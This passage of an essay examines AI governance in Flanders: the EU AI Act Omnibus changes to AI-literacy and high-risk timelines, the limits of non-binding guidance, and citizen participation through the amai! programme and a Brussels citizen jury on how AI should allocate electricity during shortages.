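The Centre describes what remains as a duty of effort. An organisation has to try, taking account of what its staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. It doesn't have to test its staff systematically. The emphasis is on support from the Commission and the member states rather than penalties.

The old duty was qualified by the words "as far as possible", so it was never absolute. But an inspector could at least ask whether the level was sufficient, whereas it is much harder to say what would breach the new duty.

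The change also shows how quickly practical guidance goes out of date. *Artificiële intelligentie in het lokaal bestuur*, a page by the association of Flemish cities and municipalities (VVSG), describes the earlier form of the duty, under which local authorities must ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. A municipality that follows this advice will do more than the law now requires, which is not a serious problem. If the law had become stricter instead, a municipality could have broken it by following outdated advice.

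Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence. The Centre stresses that the Omnibus left this stricter duty intact. However, the Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including this duty.

According to the Centre's timeline, the rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include recruitment, education, policing and access to public benefits. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

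The changes also tighten the Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can fall under the ban without intending such use if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

Another change could help public bodies check their own systems. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and reduce bias. They need appropriate safeguards and may do so only when strictly necessary, for example because synthetic or anonymised data won't do. An agency can hardly find out whether its program disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it.

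The postponement matters most to people who depend on government decisions. Data protection and anti-discrimination law already protect them, but the AI Act's specific safeguards for benefits and policing won't apply for another year. Until then, much depends on what agencies do voluntarily.

### Guidance without enforcement

Anyone who relies on toolkits is in a weak position, because an agency can attend the workshop, adopt the principles and carry on as before. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar gap between what guidance on responsible AI recommends about involving stakeholders and what companies do, and the tensions that discourage companies from following it. Some civil society groups want the state to do more than advise. Kif Kif's *Zo moet de federale regering digitaal racisme aanpakken*, for example, calls on the Belgian federal government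 to develop an effective policy against digital racism.

Heyman is not known to have answered this objection in the press. In the paper with De Moor, he and his co-authors worry more about too many rules than about weak enforcement.

The Centre's work suggests in reply, however, that a rule achieves little if the people who must follow it don't know how. Practical aids such as ALLY are based on this idea. Maccarini presents ALLY, which the Centre introduced with FARI, as a guide to setting up a governance strategy for trustworthy AI. The Centre also offers practical courses on responsible AI, covering ethical and legal questions. The history of the AI Act gives this reply some support, since the high-risk rules were postponed partly because the technical standards organisations needed to comply with them weren't ready.

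Zuhal Demir, the Flemish education minister, told Belga that schools would keep "full autonomy" over how they use AI, while Flanders would provide clear safety rules so that schools needn't assess every legal, technical and ethical risk individually. A primary school with one part-time IT coordinator can't do that assessment, even under threat of a fine.

So the reply works for organisations that want to use AI responsibly but lack the skills, but not for those that are unwilling. If an agency discovers that its program treats one group unfairly but saves a lot of money, a guide won't make it stop. It is unclear how common each kind of organisation is in Flanders. The surveys of Flemish companies covered AI adoption rather than responsible use, and managers are more likely to admit to a lack of skills than to a lack of will.

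For public bodies, the Flemish government can partly combine guidance with enforcement, because it can instruct its own administration even though it can't rewrite the AI Act. The procedures that the Centre recommends are still advice, but the government could make them compulsory and have its auditor check that they are followed.

### Ethics from the start

Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, told the weekly Knack in April 2026 that ethics should be part of technological development from the beginning and not only be added afterwards through regulation. When Hulstaert asked him what ethical AI is, in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, he answered that we don't entirely know yet.

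This is close to how FARI describes Heyman's own research. The difference is mostly political. Coeckelbergh moves quickly from ethics to who has power over the technology and what a government can do against private companies. He told Hulstaert that a few billionaires largely determine what our future looks like, and that the European Commission is weakening its rules while big tech grows more powerful. De Moor, Heyman and their co-authors had the opposite concern, that Europe regulates too eagerly.

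He agrees with them that regulation alone isn't enough, but goes further, arguing that Europe should build its own technology that meets high ethical standards and is good enough to be a credible alternative. He is also wary of companies that present themselves as ethical, because that position is often strategic too. Heymans and Heyman want researchers to study this kind of motive.

Starting early has a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, it is hard to change. According to VUB, Heyman contributed to a 2024 talk on AI in public education that dealt with this "control dilemma". The dilemma doesn't refute Coeckelbergh, but it means that ethics at the start can't replace later checks. The Centre's advice to maintain governance throughout a system's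 life makes sense for the same reason.

When a Flemish agency licenses a language model from an American company, the developers have already made most of the important choices, so the agency can't build its values into the training. It can refuse to buy the model, or demand information and safeguards in the contract. A government that negotiates for all its agencies at once will get further with such demands than a single municipality.

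## How citizens should have a say

Heyman thinks that the people who will live with a system should help an agency work out which safeguards to put in the contract. He makes the case most fully in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), written with Ana Pop Stefanija, a postdoctoral researcher at imec-SMIT. They argue that most AI ethics is "vertical": experts draw up general principles, and the people affected rarely get to speak. They wanted to know whether a citizen jury could do better. In a citizen jury, a small group of citizens hear evidence, deliberate and give a joint judgement on a public question.

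### Why ask people who aren't experts

People know things about their own lives that developers don't. An engineer may know how much electricity a flat uses but not that the woman who lives there can't get out when the lift stops. Pop Stefanija and Heyman draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who describes two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. Listeners may take someone less seriously because of her race, gender or class, or she may lack the concepts to make sense of what is happening to her. A jury includes such people and gives them time and information to work out how to describe their experiences.

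Pop Stefanija gives an example in *Ana Pop Stefanija*, an interview with Léa Rogliano of FARI. The Dutch authorities used an algorithm with racial profiling criteria to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, and wrongly accused many families. The prime minister resigned over the scandal in 2021. It supports her argument only in part, because many parents had protested for years, and officials could have known what the parents knew if they had listened.

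Choices about AI are also choices between values. If electricity runs short, engineers can calculate how much is left, but they aren't trained to decide whether a family with a baby should get power before a man who works from home. Pop Stefanija and Heyman consider juries suitable for questions like this, which involve trade-offs and have no clear right answer.

Badly informed citizens can't judge such questions either. In the paper with De Moor, Heyman and his co-authors complained that citizens get one-sided information. In *Co-creating Artificial Intelligence*, Duerinckx, Veeckman and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of 4,006 people in eight European countries who rated their own knowledge of AI as rather low but felt very positive about it. Duerinckx and colleagues suspect that utopian stories have inflated people's expectations. Heyman and Pop Stefanija also gave a talk on AI hype in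 January 2024, but VUB gives no method, participants or findings for it.

"Participation" can mean different things. A grid operator informs residents when it explains how it will divide scarce electricity, and consults them when it asks for their views, which it may then ignore. In co-creation, residents help write the rules. They make the decision only if the operator has to accept the outcome.

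### How amai! works

The programme amai! (Flemish slang for "oh my!") does some of each. The Centre runs it with Scivil, the Flemish knowledge centre for citizen science, and the Flemish government funds it under the AI plan. Since 2021 it has looked for people who care about social issues but have no particular interest in AI.

Each edition starts with the question "How can AI benefit your daily life?" Anyone can submit an idea, online or at an event such as a science festival. Staff group the ideas under climate, mobility, health and work. In the first and third editions, citizens, civil society organisations, AI specialists and policymakers then worked out possible projects together. Consortia apply for money to carry out a project, a jury of experts removes the weaker proposals, and the public votes on the rest. The winners must involve citizens in the work, for instance by asking them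 to collect data or test an app.

*Amai! Co-creating AI-based solutions for societal challenges* (Verstraelen, Duerinckx and colleagues, 2022) reports that the public sent in 352 ideas for the first edition, and the sessions turned these into 34 concepts. AI experts approved 17 of the concepts, and consortia submitted 12 proposals. An expert jury passed seven of the proposals, and voters chose four of those for funding.

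| Edition | Proposals | Public voters | Funded projects | Maximum per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2,955 | 4 | €75,000 |
| Second | 9 | 2,455 | 5 | €75,000 |
| Third | 33 | 8,026 | 5 | €125,000 |

A public vote can become a popularity contest, because every consortium asks its own network to vote. The organisers therefore required voters to choose three proposals, and in the third edition they added a citizen jury. Its 15 members met on two Saturdays, agreed on criteria, questioned the applicants and ranked the proposals by their impact on society. The jury's first choice received funding.

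Duerinckx and colleagues count 988 ideas and 14 funded projects over the three editions. Scivil's *Amai!*, a later poster, gives totals of over 1,000 ideas and 17 projects. The first 14 projects received at most 1.3 million euros together, whereas the AI plan started with 32 million a year. Citizens have a real say, but over a very small part of what Flanders spends on AI.

The first four projects were a sensor and app to record the condition of cycle paths, an assistant that advises people with type 1 diabetes on what to eat during exercise, a map of city trees, and live subtitles for pupils who are still learning Dutch. It is less clear what happens to such projects when their funding ends, and choosing them democratically matters little if nobody uses the prototypes. *From Idea to Impact* (Duerinckx, Bers and colleagues, 2026) mentions difficulties in finding follow-up funding, keeping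 partners involved and getting results into policy or practice.

Heyman did not write these accounts. He leads the sixth edition, which runs from March 2026 to February 2027. Its subtitle describes citizen participation as a "versterkende laag" (reinforcing layer) in Flemish AI innovation. Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Vacature jobstudent*, a job advertisement for autumn 2026, mentions citizen panels and co-creation sessions, but it is too early to judge what they will achieve.

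### From litter to drones

In the second edition, 16 similar ideas from the public led to a project on litter. A consortium proposed to find out whether citizens' drone data, combined with image recognition, could help map the effects of litter on biodiversity. That edition had no co-creation sessions, so the people who sent in the ideas had no organised chance to discuss the plan before the consortium applied. The proposal satisfied the experts and was one of the five that were funded.

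Citizens therefore raised the subject, had a vote on the proposal and could help gather the data, but they had much less influence on the kind of solution. The call required AI, and the experts scored each proposal partly on what AI added. Someone annoyed by cans on the roadside might have preferred more bins or a deposit on cans, but amai! couldn't fund either.

Their influence also stopped once there was a map. A municipality still has to decide whether to clean up more often, fine people or do nothing, and amai! has no power over that decision.

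### A jury on power shortages

Pop Stefanija and Heyman asked a jury of Brussels residents how a hypothetical AI system should divide electricity among households during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. FARI and Innoviris, the Brussels research funder, paid for the project.

About 100 people volunteered after online and street campaigns. An algorithm selected 20 of them to match the population of Brussels on characteristics such as age, education and place of residence. The jury met for three eight-hour days, at least two weeks apart. Jurors spent about a third of the time learning, with help from a computer scientist, a legal scholar and a folder of take-home reading.

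The jurors then wrote short utopian or dystopian stories about a future with the system, and an image generator illustrated them. They listed 29 kinds of household and gave priority to five. They also had to choose between two fictional households at a time, knowing very little about either. The hypothetical exercise became emotional, and jurors appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity.

They ended with seven principles. Four require the system to guarantee everyone's primary needs, redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people, cut nobody off without checking their situation, and take users' objections into account. The other three concern discriminatory data, privacy and access to the algorithms.

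Pop Stefanija and Heyman acknowledge that their jurors produced a list of abstract principles similar to those they had criticised experts for producing. This comparison is a little hard on the jurors. An engineer could test a design against the rule about checking someone's situation first, and by adopting the principle of solidarity the jurors took a side on who should get the electricity. But they didn't settle how much a household should give up, or who would check people's situations at night when half the city is short of power.

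The jury was a form of co-creation in which residents wrote a list of rules, but nobody had to follow them. The residents had no influence beyond the list, because there was no dataset, model or plan to apply it to. Pop Stefanija told Rogliano that if the project continued, it would be very important to take the results to AI designers and policymakers. VUB lists a report by her and Heyman on ethical AI in energy crises, dated December 2024, as unpublished.

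In June 2025, Pop Stefanija and Heyman gave "Let people decide", a conference talk on citizen juries. VUB's entry for the talk has no abstract, but their paper, which the journal received three weeks later, describes the method and findings more fully.

### Cards for designing with users

The Human-AI Collaboration Cards are meant for systems that developers are already planning. Heyman made them in September 2024 with Pop Stefanija and two other colleagues for PEER, a European project on AI assistants for tasks such as route planning. According to imec-SMIT's *Human-AI Collaboration Cards* (2024), the cards represent parts of an AI system, which future users can combine in a workshop to design the collaboration they would like. The workshop should produce a list of requirements. Users of a route planner might decide, for example, whether it may change their route without asking.

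One of PEER's test cases is a route planner for Amsterdam that adapts to what each user can manage. The city describes in openresearch.amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* how it designed a prototype with people with mobility impairments, involving them through an interest group. The description doesn't mention the cards. imec-SMIT labels the cards a "concept" and reports no participants or findings, so they don't yet show that this way of working leads to better systems.

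### Who turns up

Heyman isn't known to have used the press to defend citizen participation either, so the jury paper is the only known source for his replies to criticism. He and Pop Stefanija raise most of the objections in it themselves.

Participants are rarely representative. In Brussels, 14 of the 20 selected residents came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third. All had volunteered, often because they were already interested in AI or civic life. Of the 56 applicants for the amai! jury, 68% were over 50 and 61% had a higher education degree. The organisers balanced the final group by gender, but people under 35 and people with only primary education remained underrepresented.

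Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit the bias and reply that surveys and focus groups have it too. Pop Stefanija added in her interview that researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to find, such as students, and that the jury reached people researchers seldom meet. Both replies are fair if the purpose is to learn from the jurors. One juror who depends on medical equipment at home can point out a problem that the designers missed, even if she is not typical. The replies are much weaker if the jury is to decide who gets electricity, because nine volunteers have no obvious right to decide that for more than a million people.

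The amai! team have tried to reach some of the people who stay away. In *Amai! Inclusive AI Education for the Digitally Vulnerable*, Vandermaesen describes lessons on deepfakes (convincing fake videos) for adults with low literacy. The team learned by sitting in on classes that they had overestimated the learners' digital skills, which is good evidence that designers need to meet the people they design for. The project has reached over 100 educators and volunteers, but so far it mostly informs this group about AI rather than giving them a vote on it.

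### The question jurors couldn't ask

Participation can also make a decision look democratic when someone else has already made it. In Brussels, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should divide the electricity at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija and Heyman themselves published this complaint, the sharpest known criticism of the jury.

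They explain that their research project was about AI, which required a narrower focus. They accept that the juror's question was legitimate and that such limits can lead to "participation-washing", where organisers use citizens to approve aims they have already set. The episode is especially awkward for Heyman because his own jury left out the most obvious alternative, while he complains that nobody asks about alternatives to the future that companies present.

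The question came up anyway. After struggling with the fictional households, the jurors seemed to conclude that some dilemmas may be too complex for an AI system. Letting them say so in their recommendations would have been more useful.

Part of the problem with amai! is its purpose. In its description of the fourth edition, VUB says the programme's general aim is to raise public support for AI in Flanders. PEER has a comparable aim. It addresses barriers to accepting AI, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. People may well accept a system more readily because they helped improve it, but an organiser who needs them to accept it has a reason not to ask whether they want it.

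The amai! team do make room for criticism. In the second edition, 118 people took part in four workshops on their concerns and on the conditions AI should meet. The team say people find it hard to come up with ideas and identify risks at the same time, so they leave the risks for longer sessions. That is reasonable at a busy festival stand, but it means most visitors consider only AI's possible benefits.

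As a more thorough remedy, Pop Stefanija and Heyman propose letting the people affected choose the problem. Residents might then have started with energy bills or badly insulated flats and perhaps never turned to AI, a risk that a funder with a budget for AI would have to accept.

### Too early or too late

Collingridge's dilemma applies to citizens too. The Brussels jurors, who joined early, kept asking what data the system would use and how it would reach its decisions, and the researchers couldn't tell them. Pop Stefanija and Heyman blame this lack of answers for much of the principles' vagueness. They still defend starting early, because participation often serves only to fix problems afterwards, and they suggest repeating the process with a more mature technology. Most projects that amai! funds already use mature technology, which makes them easier to discuss but leaves fewer basic choices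 open.

The sensible approach is to ask people about a system's purpose before anyone builds it, about its design when there is a prototype, and about its effects once it is in use. This takes time and money. The Brussels jury took about nine months from preparation to report, and the organisers had to pay the jurors and an outside facilitation firm.

Pop Stefanija suggested to Rogliano that a permanent citizen jury on AI could advise on policy and technology development. The jury could return to the same system at each stage without recruiting and training new members every time. However, it would have to retain its members, and the Brussels jury had lost more than half of those selected by the third session.
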